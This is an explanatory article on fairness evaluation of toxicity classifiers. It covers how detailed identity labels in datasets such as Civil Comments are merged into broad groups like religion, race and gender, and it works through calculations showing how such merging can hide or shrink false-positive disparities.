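# Grouping Fine-Grained Identity Labels into Broad Categories for Fairness Evaluation

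## Identity labels, sensitive groups and how a disparity is measured

Fairness evaluation in machine learning checks whether a model makes more or different mistakes on some groups than on others. The groups come from identity labels in the test data, and many datasets use detailed labels such as Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, bisexual and transgender. Researchers often merge these fine-grained labels into a few broad groups, such as religion, race and gender, before measuring disparities. This merging, called coarsening, gives larger samples and fewer numbers to report, but it can also hide a disparity, shrink it or change its meaning. Most of the evidence comes from toxicity classifiers, which score online comments so that moderators can find the abusive ones.

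Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the comment "Our Muslim neighbours run the food bank on Fridays" as toxic. An evaluator could count this as an error on comments about Muslims, on comments about religion, or on comments about any identity.

### What an identity label describes

An identity label on a comment can describe the comment's subject, the target it attacks, its author, or the rater who judged whether it was toxic. The food-bank comment is about Muslims but has no target, because it attacks nobody. A reader can't tell from the text whether its author is Muslim.

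Toxicity studies mostly sort comments into mention-based groups, which are sets of texts that refer to an identity, whoever wrote them. They do this partly because the writers are unknown. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021), which compares more than a dozen language models as toxicity classifiers, lists the lack of author demographics first among its reasons for grouping this way. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face data unlike their training data, also groups by mention and cites the anonymity of online comments. Grouping by mention also suits the bias being studied. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) notes that toxicity models tend to associate the names of often-attacked groups, such as "gay" and "muslim", with toxicity. This association can lead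 a model to misclassify a harmless comment that mentions Muslims, whatever the writer's own religion.

Target labels suit research on slurs, where every text of interest attacks someone. They cannot replace subject labels in a fairness test, because a harmless comment has no target. A Muslim group built from target labels would contain no harmless comments, so it could not show how many harmless comments about Muslims a classifier wrongly flags. Subject and target can also differ in toxic text. For example, a comment that praises Christians in order to insult Muslims has both groups as subjects but only Muslims as its target.

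Grouping comments by their authors' identity can reveal a different fault. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which Perspective API, Google's public toxicity scorer, gave higher scores to comments in African American English than to other comments. A comment in that dialect need not mention any identity, so an evaluation that groups comments only by the identities they mention would miss the problem.

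Goyal and colleagues had three pools of US raters (African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither) score the same 25,500 comments for toxicity on a four-point scale, with five ratings per comment from each pool. The African American pool's average differed from the control pool's by a point or more on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did on 12.5%. Averages of five ratings are noisy, so chance must account for some of these differences, which ran in both directions. But 71% of the high-disagreement comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments with no disagreement. Fairness tests treat raters' labels as correct, so some of a model's "errors" on identity comments would be correct answers if other people had done the rating.

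Some papers confuse these meanings. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023) describes the labels in Civil Comments, the main dataset in this field, as the gender, race and religion of each commenter. TensorFlow's catalogue page for the dataset states that the original release has no user ids, so there is no way to look up a commenter's religion. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) calls the label a "targeted identity", although raters marked any identity the text referred to. These errors don't affect the calculations, but they change what a reader may conclude. A high error rate under "Muslim" can show only that the classifier silences talk about Muslims, but a reader who thinks the labels describe commenters would conclude that it silences Muslim users.

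### The Civil Comments data

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin for independent news sites. When it closed in 2017, its owners left a public archive of comments written on about 50 English-language sites between 2015 and 2017. Jigsaw, a Google unit, then had crowd raters label the comments and used them for a public competition, so many papers call the data "Jigsaw". Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw described a set of 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels, of which 450,000 also had identity labels. The 1.8 million comments are the competition's training portion. Two test portions of 97,320 comments each bring the total to about two million, of which 448,000 (22%) have identity labels.

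Raters labelled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", where toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. Duchêne and colleagues report ten raters per comment, and more than 100 for some, but the sample row on Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* shows four, so ten is not a firm minimum.

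Raters labeled the identities mentioned in each comment by answering questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" from a list of options. People can catch references that a keyword search would miss, such as Borkan and colleagues' examples "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god." The released files include 24 options.

| Category | Labels |
|---|---|
| Gender | male, female, transgender, other gender |
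| Sexual orientation | heterosexual; homosexual, gay or lesbian; bisexual; other sexual orientation |
| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other religion |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, White, Asian, Latino, other race or ethnicity |
| Disability | physical; intellectual or learning; psychiatric or mental illness; other disability |

The table in the 2019 paper lists 23 options. It omits "Asian", although the paper's results include that label, and Duchêne and colleagues repeat the omission.

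The dataset stores each answer as the fraction of raters who gave it. If eight of ten raters choose "Muslim" for the food-bank comment, its Muslim score is 0.8. Researchers usually convert the fractions to yes or no using a cutoff of one half, but they treat ties differently. The Hugging Face card defines a comment as toxic if its toxicity score is 0.5 or more, while Baldini and colleagues require more than 0.5. Even splits are common with ten raters, so two papers can start from slightly different sets of toxic comments.

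An identity field is blank when no rater checked the comment for identities, and zero when raters checked but did not choose that identity. In the sample row, every identity field is blank and the count of identity raters is 0. Code that fills the blanks with zeros will group about 1.55 million comments that were never checked for identities with those that "do not mention Muslims".

The 448,000 labelled comments are not a random sample either. Jigsaw preselected some of them using models from earlier rounds of identity labelling, so that raters would see identity content frequently. The share of labelled comments that mention Muslims is therefore a poor guide to the share on the original sites. The sample probably also has too few comments that refer to an identity in ways the earlier models failed to recognise, which could make a classifier that misses the same references look more accurate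 than it is.

### From counts to a disparity

The measurement relies mainly on two rates. The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags. For one of its training methods, *WILDS* gives the accuracy on toxic and on harmless test comments for each identity, and it lists the group sizes separately. Multiplying each accuracy by the matching group size gives the approximate number of comments classified correctly.

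| Comments that mention | Toxic | Toxic and flagged | Harmless | Harmless but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1,627 | 1,173 | 5,355 | 1,034 |
| Christians | 1,260 | 872 | 12,101 | 895 |

For comments that mention Muslims, the true positive rate is 1,173 / 1,627 = 0.721 and the false positive rate is 1,034 / 5,355 = 0.193. The food-bank comment would be one of the 1,034 false positives. For comments that mention Christians, the rates are 0.692 and 0.074. A harmless comment that mentioned Muslims was therefore 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as one that mentioned Christians.

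The usual standard for comparing such rates is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* for decisions about people, such as loans. A classifier satisfies it if its prediction is independent of group membership among examples with the same true label. For yes-or-no predictions, this requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. A classifier that makes no mistakes always satisfies equalized odds, even when toxicity varies by subject. Borkan and colleagues found that 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so even a perfect classifier would violate a rule requiring equal flagging rates for every group.

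Real classifiers miss the standard by some margin, and the equalized-odds gap puts a number on it. Baldini and colleagues take the larger of the two absolute differences:

gap = max( |TPR of the group − TPR of the comparison group| , |FPR of the group − FPR of the comparison group| )

In the table, the true positive rates differ by 0.029 and the false positive rates by 0.119, so the gap is the larger of the two, 0.119. Some studies average the differences instead, which would give 0.074 and make the larger difference less visible. Either way, a single figure loses information. A gap of 0.119 could equally come from missed abuse or from a classifier that favours comments about Muslims, and readers need the underlying rates to know which.

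A report should also state the comparison group. The worked example compares one named identity with another, while Baldini and colleagues compare a group with its complement, such as comments on religion with all other comments. Raters never labelled most comments for identity, however, so the "no religion" side inevitably contains some comments about religion. In an appendix, Baldini and colleagues argue that one can use the rate over the whole dataset as the reference instead, since it needs no identity labels. If the group makes up a share w of the comments with a given true label, its difference from the whole dataset is (1 − w) times its difference from its complement. Comments on religion are 3.4% of their test set, so the two references give nearly the same result; for a group that covered a third of the data, the difference would shrink by a third. Their argument assumes that having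 enough labelled comments on religion is sufficient, but these must also resemble the unlabelled ones, which Jigsaw's preselection gives some reason to doubt.

Worst-group accuracy doesn't require a comparison group. *WILDS* splits the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and harmless, and reports the lowest accuracy among the resulting 16 sets. On toxic comments, accuracy equals the true positive rate, and on harmless comments, it equals one minus the false positive rate. Without this split, two groups could show the same accuracy even if the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments in one and missed toxic comments in the other.

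For the same model, worst-group accuracy is 69.2%, the lowest of the 16 accuracies, and it comes from toxic comments that mention Christians. Accuracy on harmless comments that mention Muslims is well above that, at 80.7%, so it doesn't affect this measure, even though those comments account for the whole 0.119 gap. A study that reported only worst-group accuracy would therefore miss the food-bank problem. A different set could also rank lowest in another training run, since three others are within about three points of the lowest and the standard deviation between runs is around two points.

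All these numbers depend on a cut-off, the score above which the classifier flags a comment. Borkan and colleagues object that the choice of cut-off can change results drastically, and they propose measures that don't need one. Three of these build on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *WILDS* rejects AUC within a single identity as potentially misleading, because that measure assumes each identity could have its own cut-off. The objection is fair for a moderation system with one cut-off for everybody. It applies less to the other two AUC measures, which compare one identity's harmless comments with everyone else's toxic ones, and one identity's toxic comments with everyone else's harmless ones.

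False positives and false negatives harm different people. Baldini and colleagues liken a false positive to censorship, which is especially harmful when it reduces minority voices in a conversation. A false negative leaves abuse in place, and people who read it may feel threatened or disrespected. Mention-based groups tie these harms only loosely to an identity, because the person whose comment is wrongly removed may not belong to the group it mentions. *WILDS* weights both errors equally but acknowledges that this may not suit a deployed system.

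Definitions borrowed from lending need some care for the same reason. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which equalizes only the true positive rate across groups. In their setting a positive is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, so the standard applies to people who deserve the benefit. In toxicity data a positive is an abusive comment. The same formula would measure only whether the classifier catches abuse equally well across groups, and would leave out the harmless comments it wrongly flags.

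### The levels of detail in use

Researchers have measured these rates on Civil Comments at several levels of detail. Borkan et al. and Duchêne et al. both report separate results for each label with enough comments. In this approach, the food-bank comment counts under "Muslim".

*WILDS* merges some of the 24 labels and drops others to reach eight groups: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), which presents a later version of Google's scorer, uses the same eight groups and reports the lowest accuracy among them. The food-bank comment stays under "Muslim" in this grouping. If the neighbours had been Jewish, it would fall under "other religions", which also includes Hindus, Buddhists and atheists.

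Baldini and colleagues use three broad groups for most of their analysis: religion, race and gender, with sexual orientation included in gender. Mentions of Muslim and Jewish neighbours therefore both fall under religion, along with the far more numerous comments about Christians. The *WILDS* files have an even broader field, "identity_any", which combines every identity in the original data, including disability. It puts the food-bank comment in the same group as remarks about men, White people and mental illness.

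## Drawing up the mapping from detailed labels to broad groups

Grouping fine-grained labels requires a mapping that assigns each label to a broad group or leaves it out. It also requires rules for turning raters' answers into group membership, because two evaluators using the same mapping could otherwise form different groups.

The choice of broad groups should depend on what the evaluation is meant to find out. Baldini and colleagues want a classifier's errors not to depend on whether a comment mentions religion, race or gender, so they treat each of these as a single topic. A news site that wants to know whether its filter removes too much discussion of Muslims needs a Muslim group. An evaluator checking a platform against its own rules can copy the platform's categories, but these differ between platforms. *HateXScore* (2026), a set of measures for judging explanations of hate-speech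 decisions, lists the groups named in several policies. Twitter's policy has separate entries for sex, gender identity and sexual orientation, while another policy puts all three in one entry and also groups caste with race and ethnicity.

### Which labels to merge

Evaluators usually merge labels because the separate groups are too small. *WILDS* combined labels so that it could estimate each group's accuracy better, and Baldini and colleagues note that most subgroups make up well under 1% of their data. They also point to overlap between groups. In their Civil Comments test data, 40% of the comments that mention men also mention women, so separate groups for men and women would share many of the same comments.

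*TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023), a project that builds tools for finding identity terms in text, puts race, nationality and ethnicity in one group because these concepts overlap and cultures separate them differently. For similar reasons, it uses a single group for sexual orientation, gender identity, gender expression and sex characteristics.

The table compares their scheme with three others. Two are for Civil Comments, and the third is Baldini and colleagues' grouping for *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab.

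| Mapping | Religion | Race or ethnicity | Gender and sexuality | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldini and colleagues, Civil Comments | One group of seven labels, including Jewish and atheist | One group of five labels | One group of eight labels, including transgender, gay and heterosexual | Disability |
| *WILDS*, Civil Comments | Christian; Muslim; other religions (Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other) | Black; White | Male; female; LGBTQ (gay or lesbian, bisexual, other orientation, transgender, other gender) | Heterosexual, Asian, Latino, other race, disability |
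| Baldini and colleagues, HateXplain | One group: Islam, Christian, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist | One group: African, Arab, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic | One group: men, women | Heterosexual, gay |
| Klu and Sethi | One group, including Jewish | One group, joined with nationality | One group, including transgender, gay, man and woman | Disability, age and all other categories |

Baldini and colleagues group different labels under "gender" in their two datasets. The group includes comments about gay and bisexual people on Civil Comments but covers only men and women on HateXplain, even though HateXplain has labels for sexual orientation. A difference between the two "gender" results could therefore come from the mapping rather than from the classifiers or the posts. Their text also counts comments about Muslims under religion, but their published list of Civil Comments labels omits "Muslim", so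 anyone who copied the list would lose the second most common religion label.

Keeping sexual orientation separate from gender is more common. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) tabulates the target groups in earlier hate-speech definitions and datasets, most of which list the two separately. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, also separate them in Civil Comments, sorting all 24 labels into the five categories shown in the earlier table of labels.

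Merging labels is easier to defend when they share more than a category name. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, tested this for hateful posts. They drew posts from four datasets, including Civil Comments and HateXplain, and sorted the hateful ones by target into ten groups, such as Jews, women and Latinx people. They trained a classifier on each group's posts and tested each classifier on all ten groups. They scored the classifiers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the hateful posts and raises few false alarms.

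| Training and test posts target | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| The same identity | 69 |
| Different identities in the same category | 42 |
| Identities in different categories | 28 |

Hate speech is only slightly more alike within a category than across categories. Moving to another identity in the same category causes a 27-point drop, about two-thirds of the drop from moving to another category.

The averages also combine pairs with very different scores. A classifier trained on hate speech against Muslims and Arabs scored 57 on posts against Jews. A classifier trained on posts against Jews scored only 26 on posts against Muslims and Arabs, while one trained on posts against women scored 42 on the same test. The posts against women were the largest training set, which may explain part of that gap, although Yoder and colleagues doubt that size made much difference.

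They also tried dividing the targets by social power. A classifier trained on hate speech against marginalised groups scored 61 on posts against dominant groups, such as men and White people. One trained on posts against dominant groups scored 58, though it had far fewer training posts. This gives little reason to replace religion, race and gender with a split by power, at least if the aim is to group similar language.

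This evidence covers only hateful posts, and a fairness test also needs harmless ones. Christians and Muslims share a category, but the *WILDS* classifier in the earlier worked example wrongly flagged harmless comments about Muslims far more often than those about Christians. Groups that receive similar abuse can have different false positive rates, so an evaluator should check each label's rate before merging, wherever there are enough comments to measure it.

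### Labels that fit more than one group

All four mappings treat "Jewish" as a religious label, and Klu and Sethi's instructions to raters give "jewish" as an example of a religion term. But Yoder and colleagues point out that hate speech targets Jews by both religious and racial characteristics. The words most typical of antisemitic posts in their data include "holocaust", "hitler" and "zionist", and none of the top ten concerns worship or belief. The list for posts against Christians includes "priest", "bible" and "church". A religion group that contains both labels therefore mixes different kinds of abuse.

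An evaluator could put the label "Jewish" under both religion and race, since mention-based groups can overlap, but the two groups' results would then partly rest on the same comments. Making Jewish a separate group avoids this problem if it has enough comments. If it doesn't, the evaluator can calculate the gap with the label under religion and then under race to see whether the conclusion changes, which requires no new ratings or retraining.

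References to Arabs raise a related problem. HateXplain has "Arab" under race and "Islam" under religion. Yoder and colleagues use a single group for "Muslims and Arabs" because the posts often conflate the two, although they say they do not condone this. Civil Comments has no Arab label, so raters who see a comment about Arabs must choose a label such as "other race or ethnicity" or "Muslim", or leave the identity out. The same sentence could therefore count under race in HateXplain and under religion in Civil Comments, even if the evaluator used the same group names for both.

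Schäfer and colleagues' mapping puts transgender people under gender, *WILDS* puts them under LGBTQ, and the other two mappings that cover them use a joint group for gender and sexuality. The choice matters because comments about men and women far outnumber those about transgender people. The *WILDS* test data has 14,295 comments that mention men and 16,449 that mention women, but only 4,426 for all five LGBTQ labels together. In a gender group, comments about men and women would determine almost the entire result, and a classifier could perform very badly on comments about transgender people without changing that result much.

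The language of the comments also gives some support to the LGBTQ placement. In Yoder and colleagues' experiment, a classifier trained on hate speech against LGBTQ+ people scored only 29 on posts against women and 32 on posts against men. In *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used almost 40,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit to train models to recognise which groups a comment is about. Their model recognised comments about transgender people substantially better than comments about men, although the two were about equally common. This is probably because comments about transgender people use more distinctive words, which a toxicity classifier could also learn to associate with abuse.

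Transgender is a gender identity, so it does not belong in a group called "sexual orientation". An evaluator studying gender discrimination may need to put it under gender, regardless of the vocabulary used. In that case, a separate result for the transgender label would show any differences masked by the larger labels in the combined gender result.

Whether atheists belong with religious believers depends on what the group stands for. Baldini and colleagues define their group as any reference to religion and give atheists as an example. This makes sense for a group based on topic, because a comment about people who reject religion is still about religion. Sachdeva and colleagues also list atheists under religion. The atheist label fits less well in the *WILDS* group "other religions", because readers will probably take that name to mean religious minorities. Low accuracy there could come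 from comments about Jews, Hindus or people with no religion. A name such as "Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other" is clumsy but makes clear which comments the accuracy covers.

### Leftover labels

After the main merges, some labels are still too small to measure separately. An evaluator can drop them, add them to a larger group or collect them in a residual group.

When a label is dropped, its comments stay in the data. Baldini and colleagues leave out disability, so a comment about mental illness that mentions no other identity counts as "no religion", "no race" and "no gender" and joins the comparison group in all three tests. If the classifier often flags such comments by mistake, they raise the error rate that the evaluator uses as a baseline. The effect is small when the dropped labels are rare, but nobody will notice a problem with those comments if no identity group contains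 them.

*WILDS* leaves out eight of the 24 labels. Its account of the changes explains only one omission, that of psychiatric or mental illness, which had too few comments for accurate estimates. It adds that accuracy for that label seemed higher than for the other groups, so including it would probably not have changed the worst-group accuracy. It reports no similar check for Asian, Latino or heterosexual, which were also left out.

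A residual group keeps small labels in the evaluation, but its meaning depends on which labels already have their own group. "Other religion" in the original Civil Comments data excludes Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and atheists, while "other religions" in *WILDS* includes all of them. Two studies could therefore correctly report opposite results for groups with almost the same name. A size requirement also influenced which labels the *WILDS* group includes. Every *WILDS* group has at least 500 toxic test comments, and this one has 520, so even a modest cut to its list of labels would have put it below the minimum.

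Leftover labels can be very mixed in other datasets too. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024), a review of datasets of hateful communication, found that 21% of them contain targets outside its predefined categories. It labels all these targets "other" and gives celebrities as one example. A disparity for such a mixed group has no clear interpretation, so an evaluator would do better to list what the group contains, with the size of each part, than to compare the group's error rate with that of a real community.

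Another way to deal with a label that few comments carry is to have a model look for more among the unrated comments. This is difficult because models can do poorly on rare labels, as Sachdeva and colleagues found. Their model had F1 scores between 70 and 85 for gender, race, sexual orientation and religion, the four most common of their eight categories, and lower scores for national origin, politics, disability and age. Within race, it scored about 72 for comments about Black people but much lower for rare labels such as Pacific Islander and Native American. Most of its errors were missed labels rather than false alarms.

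Schäfer and colleagues saw a similar contrast on Civil Comments. Their model, trained to predict toxicity and identity together, scored 86 across the five broad categories but only 38 across the 24 detailed labels. An evaluator can therefore use models to enlarge a broad group, but the new comments will mostly mention its common identities. A machine-labelled religion group may contain an even smaller share of comments about Hindus than the rated data does.

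### Turning raters' answers into group membership

To get broad groups from the raters' fractions, the evaluator has to apply a cut-off and merge the labels. The order of these two steps can change the result.

Suppose that 4 of 10 raters mark the comment "They don't eat pork, so we grilled chicken" as Muslim and 4 others mark it as Jewish. If the evaluator applies a cut-off of one half to each label, neither passes, and the comment counts as not referring to religion, even though 8 of the 10 raters saw such a reference. If the evaluator merges the raters' answers before applying the cut-off, the religion score is 0.8 and the comment joins the group.

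Merging first requires each rater's individual answers. The fractions alone give only a range, because raters can choose several labels:

largest single fraction ≤ share who chose at least one label ≤ smaller of 1 and the sum of the fractions

In the example, the range is 0.4 to 0.8, and the true value would be 0.4 if the same four people had marked both religions. An evaluator who has only the fractions can use the range to count the comments whose membership is in doubt, which are those where no single label passes the cut-off but the sum does.

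*WILDS* and Schäfer and colleagues both first convert each label to yes or no by majority vote. They then apply the union rule, under which a comment joins the broad group if it carries any of the merged labels. Baldini and colleagues state only that a comment belongs to a group if any detailed annotation exists for it. Their counts suggest that this took more than one rater's choice, although the wording could mean that one was enough. Their religion group contains 3,316 of the 97,320 test comments, and about 15% of those with identity labels. The three religion groups in *WILDS* cover at most 18% of its labelled test comments after majority voting. A rule that accepted any rater's choice would probably have produced a much larger group.

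Applying the cut-off before merging labels favours explicit comments. Nearly every rater gives the same label to a comment that names Muslims, but raters split their votes on a vague reference to religion, so no label reaches the cut-off and the comment is counted as "no religion". For a question about religion as a topic, merging first is closer to what the raters saw. For a question about named communities, applying the cut-off first makes sense, because raters did not agree on any community for the vague comments.

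Under the union rule, confusing one merged label with another also doesn't affect the broad group. If raters label a comment about Hindus as "Buddhist", the Hindu and Buddhist groups both contain a mistake, but the religion group is correct. This is most useful for categories that people struggle to tell apart. Sachdeva and colleagues measured rater agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and found 0.80 for religion, 0.67 for race and 0.57 for national origin. Race and national origin also appeared together in more comments than almost any other pair of categories. Klu and Sethi put race, nationality and ethnicity in one group, so disagreements about which of the three applies don't affect it.

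False mentions, on the other hand, accumulate. Suppose that each of the seven religion labels is wrongly attached to 1% of the comments that have nothing to do with religion, and that these errors are independent. The chance that such a comment gets at least one false label is

1 − 0.99⁷ = 0.068

or 6.8%. If 150 of every 1,000 comments really mention religion, the other 850 add about 58 false members, and 28% of the group does not belong there. A Muslim group with 50 real members per 1,000 comments would have about 10 false ones, or 16%. False members pull a group's error rates towards those of the comparison group, so the broad group's gap would shrink more.

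The total is high because it assumes that errors are independent. Errors probably cluster on the same confusing comments, and if they coincided completely, the false-mention rate would stay at 1%. A majority vote also removes many isolated mistakes. But a rare label can add as many false mentions as a common one while adding hardly any real ones, so merging it into a group can make the group worse.

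Merging detailed labels into broad groups cannot settle whether a word refers to an identity. Klu and Sethi asked raters to find the identity terms in 337 comments from the Civil Comments dataset and assign each term to one of three broad groups. The raters agreed only about 40% of the time. When a tool highlighted likely terms, agreement rose to 76%, though some raters may simply have accepted its suggestions. Klu and Sethi chose the sample partly to expose differences between versions of the tool, so ordinary comments may be easier to label.

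Their instructions also show that results depend on how a mention is defined. Raters were to mark "muslim" and "christian" but not "church", "temple" or "mosque". When Klu and Sethi matched Civil Comments against their full list of terms, they missed 804 religion labels that the original raters had given, possibly because those raters counted places of worship and other indirect references. They missed only 27 labels for race, nationality and ethnicity. For race, the list mostly produced the opposite error, with 4,523 matches that the original raters had not labelled. Evaluators who use a word list should expect the size and direction of the errors to differ between broad groups.

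### Comments that mention several identities

Schäfer and colleagues quote a harmless comment from the data: "ISIS has killed far more Muslims than Christians." It counts once in the religion group under the union rule, but under both Muslim and Christian in *WILDS*. Adding the sizes of overlapping groups therefore counts some comments more than once, so an evaluator who wants the pooled count has to go back to the individual comments.

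A comment can belong to several broad groups if it mentions identities in different categories. Yoder and colleagues assign posts about Chinese women to both Asian people and women. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that labels used this way cannot distinguish a comment about a Black woman from one that mentions a Black person and a woman separately. A mapping that groups race and gender labels independently cannot recover the difference. If the question concerns Black women, the evaluator needs a group for that combination, and preferably raters who know to look for it.

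Some evaluators may prefer to exclude comments that mention more than one identity in a category, so that the groups don't overlap. This makes a comparison between Muslims and Christians easier to interpret. If the ISIS comment were kept and the classifier flagged it by mistake, the error would count against both groups and make them look more alike than they are.

Exclusion can remove a lot of data. In Baldini and colleagues' test set, it would delete 40% of the comments about men because they also mention women. The deleted comments also differ from the rest because they include many comparisons and arguments between groups, which may be harder to classify. Results for the remaining comments would cover only mentions of one group at a time, but a deployed filter also has to handle comments that mention several.

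Rating errors also matter more under this rule, because a false second label removes a valid comment, whereas under the union rule it would not affect membership. The cut-off also determines what counts as a second identity. With a cut-off of one half, a comment with scores of 0.9 for Muslim and 0.4 for Christian stays in the Muslim group, even though four in ten raters saw a reference to Christians.

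Excluding comments with overlapping labels has little purpose when evaluating a single broad group. A comment labeled both Muslim and Christian, for example, does no harm because both labels belong to religion. Exclusion is more useful when comparing the detailed labels. An evaluator who reports both levels can use every comment for the broad group and run the detailed comparison with and without the overlapping comments.

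Evaluators can narrow the comparison group without removing anything from the identity groups. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, take a method for estimating how common a condition is and apply it to toxic comments in the Civil Comments data. For race, gender, religion and sexual orientation, they compare comments about each subgroup with comments that do not refer to that category. For example, they compare comments about Muslims with comments that do not refer to religion. A comparison group of all comments that do not mention Muslims would include comments about Christians and Jews, so a problem shared by every religion would partly cancel out.

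## Working out what merging does to a measured gap

Once a mapping has assigned every comment to its groups, an evaluator can calculate a broad group's error rate from the size and error rate of each subgroup inside it. The evaluator can therefore work out the effect of a merge without running the classifier again.

### Deriving the pooled rate

Suppose that a broad group consists of several subgroups that share no comments. Subgroup s has nₛ harmless comments and the classifier flags fₛ of them, so its false positive rate is pₛ = fₛ / nₛ. The pooled rate P divides all the flagged comments by all N harmless comments in the broad group:

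P = (f₁ + f₂ + …) / N = (n₁/N) p₁ + (n₂/N) p₂ + …

The pooled rate is therefore an average of the subgroup rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the harmless comments. For the true positive rate, the weights are shares of the toxic comments, and for accuracy, they are shares of all comments.

When subgroups don't overlap, a merged group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so it can't fall outside their range. Merging therefore keeps worst-group accuracy the same or raises it, and keeps the difference between the highest and lowest rates the same or shrinks it, although the classifier hasn't changed.

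The rule covers any measure that scores each example and then takes the mean, which *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) calls a decomposable measure. AUC isn't one, because it compares pairs of comments, one harmless and one toxic. Suppose one subgroup has a harmless comment with a score of 0.1 and a toxic one with a score of 0.3, and another has a harmless comment at 0.5 and a toxic one at 0.7. Each subgroup has a perfect AUC of 1. After the merge, one of the four pairs is in the wrong order (the harmless 0.5 is above the toxic 0.3), so the AUC falls to 0.75. The drop reveals a real fault that the separate AUCs don't show, since no single cut-off separates harmless from toxic comments in both subgroups.

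### Merging eight groups into three

The next table applies the rule to the eight groups in *WILDS*, using the model from the earlier worked example. The merges roughly follow those of Baldini and colleagues. The calculation assumes that no comment belongs to more than one group, although some do. The model dates from 2021, so its error rates illustrate the arithmetic, not the performance of current classifiers.

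| Comments that mention | Harmless comments | Share of broad group | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 12,101 | 59% | 7.4% |
| Muslims | 5,355 | 26% | 19.3% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 15% | 12.6% |
| **Religion, pooled** | 20,436 | | **11.3%** |
| Men | 12,092 | 41% | 11.6% |
| Women | 14,179 | 48% | 10.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 3,210 | 11% | 24.0% |
| **Gender, pooled** | 29,481 | | **12.2%** |
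| Black people | 3,335 | 37% | 27.8% |
| White people | 5,723 | 63% | 26.6% |
| **Race, pooled** | 9,058 | | **27.0%** |

Merging Black and White hides almost nothing, because their false-alarm rates differ by only 1.2 points, less than either rate varies between training runs. Merging the religions hides much more, because the pooled rate of 11.3% is 8 points below the rate for comments about Muslims and makes religion look like the category with the fewest false alarms.

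The LGBTQ rate has little effect on the merged gender rate. Men and women alone would have a pooled rate of 10.7%, and adding LGBTQ people, whose rate is 24.0%, raises it by only 1.4 points. Even if the classifier flagged every harmless comment about LGBTQ people, the gender rate would be 20.5%, still well below the rate for race.

Each group's share also differs between harmless and toxic comments. Comments about Christians make up 59% of the harmless religion comments but only 37% of the toxic ones, while those about Muslims make up 26% of the harmless ones and 48% of the toxic ones. The false positive rate for "religion" therefore mostly describes comments about Christians, while comments about Muslims have the most influence on its true positive rate. The weighting has little effect on the true positive rate here, because the three groups' rates all lie between 69% and 72%.

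Because the shares act as weights, two datasets can give different broad rates even if the classifier treats each subgroup identically in both. If the numbers of harmless comments about Christians and Muslims were swapped, the religion rate would rise from 11.3% to 15.2%. Jigsaw's preselection of comments can change the broad rate in the same way. To compare datasets, an evaluator can apply the same weights to both. Equal weights for the three religion groups, for example, give 13.1%.

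Merging groups can also hide differences that run in opposite directions, because they cancel. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population in which race and gender are independent and evenly split, and a classifier that gives a positive result only to Black men and White women. Men, women, Black people and White people all have a positive rate of 50%, so comparing by race or gender alone shows no gap, even though the rate for each combination of race and gender is 0% or 100%.

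Partial cancellation is a practical problem when a team compares two versions of a model. Suppose an update lowers the false positive rate by 1 point for comments about Christians and raises it by 2 points for comments about Muslims. The religion rate falls by less than 0.1 points, while the gap between the two groups grows from 11.9 to 14.9 points. *WILDS* describes a similar trade-off in real models, where training methods that used the Black label slightly improved results for that group but reduced accuracy on some others, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people.

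A published pooled rate P is enough to limit how high a subgroup's rate could be, if the subgroup's share of the relevant comments, w, is also known. The subgroup's rate can't exceed P / w, or 100% if that is lower. For example, if religion has a rate of 11.3% and comments about Muslims make up 26% of the group, the rate for those comments is at most 43%. The limit doesn't help with small subgroups. A label that made up a tenth of "other religions" could have every harmless comment flagged while the rest of that group had a rate of 2.9%.

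*Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) makes the same point about people, warning that measuring harm to a varied group may obscure harm to its subgroups. It gives disability as an example of a very varied category and suggests interviews to find out which subgroups to measure.

### Comments that belong to several subgroups

The averaging rule fails when subgroups overlap. For example, a classifier might flag two harmless comments, one mentioning only group A and the other only group B, but not flag a third harmless comment that mentions both. Each group then has two comments, one of them flagged, so its false positive rate is 1/2. The merged group has three comments, two of them flagged, so its rate is 2/3.

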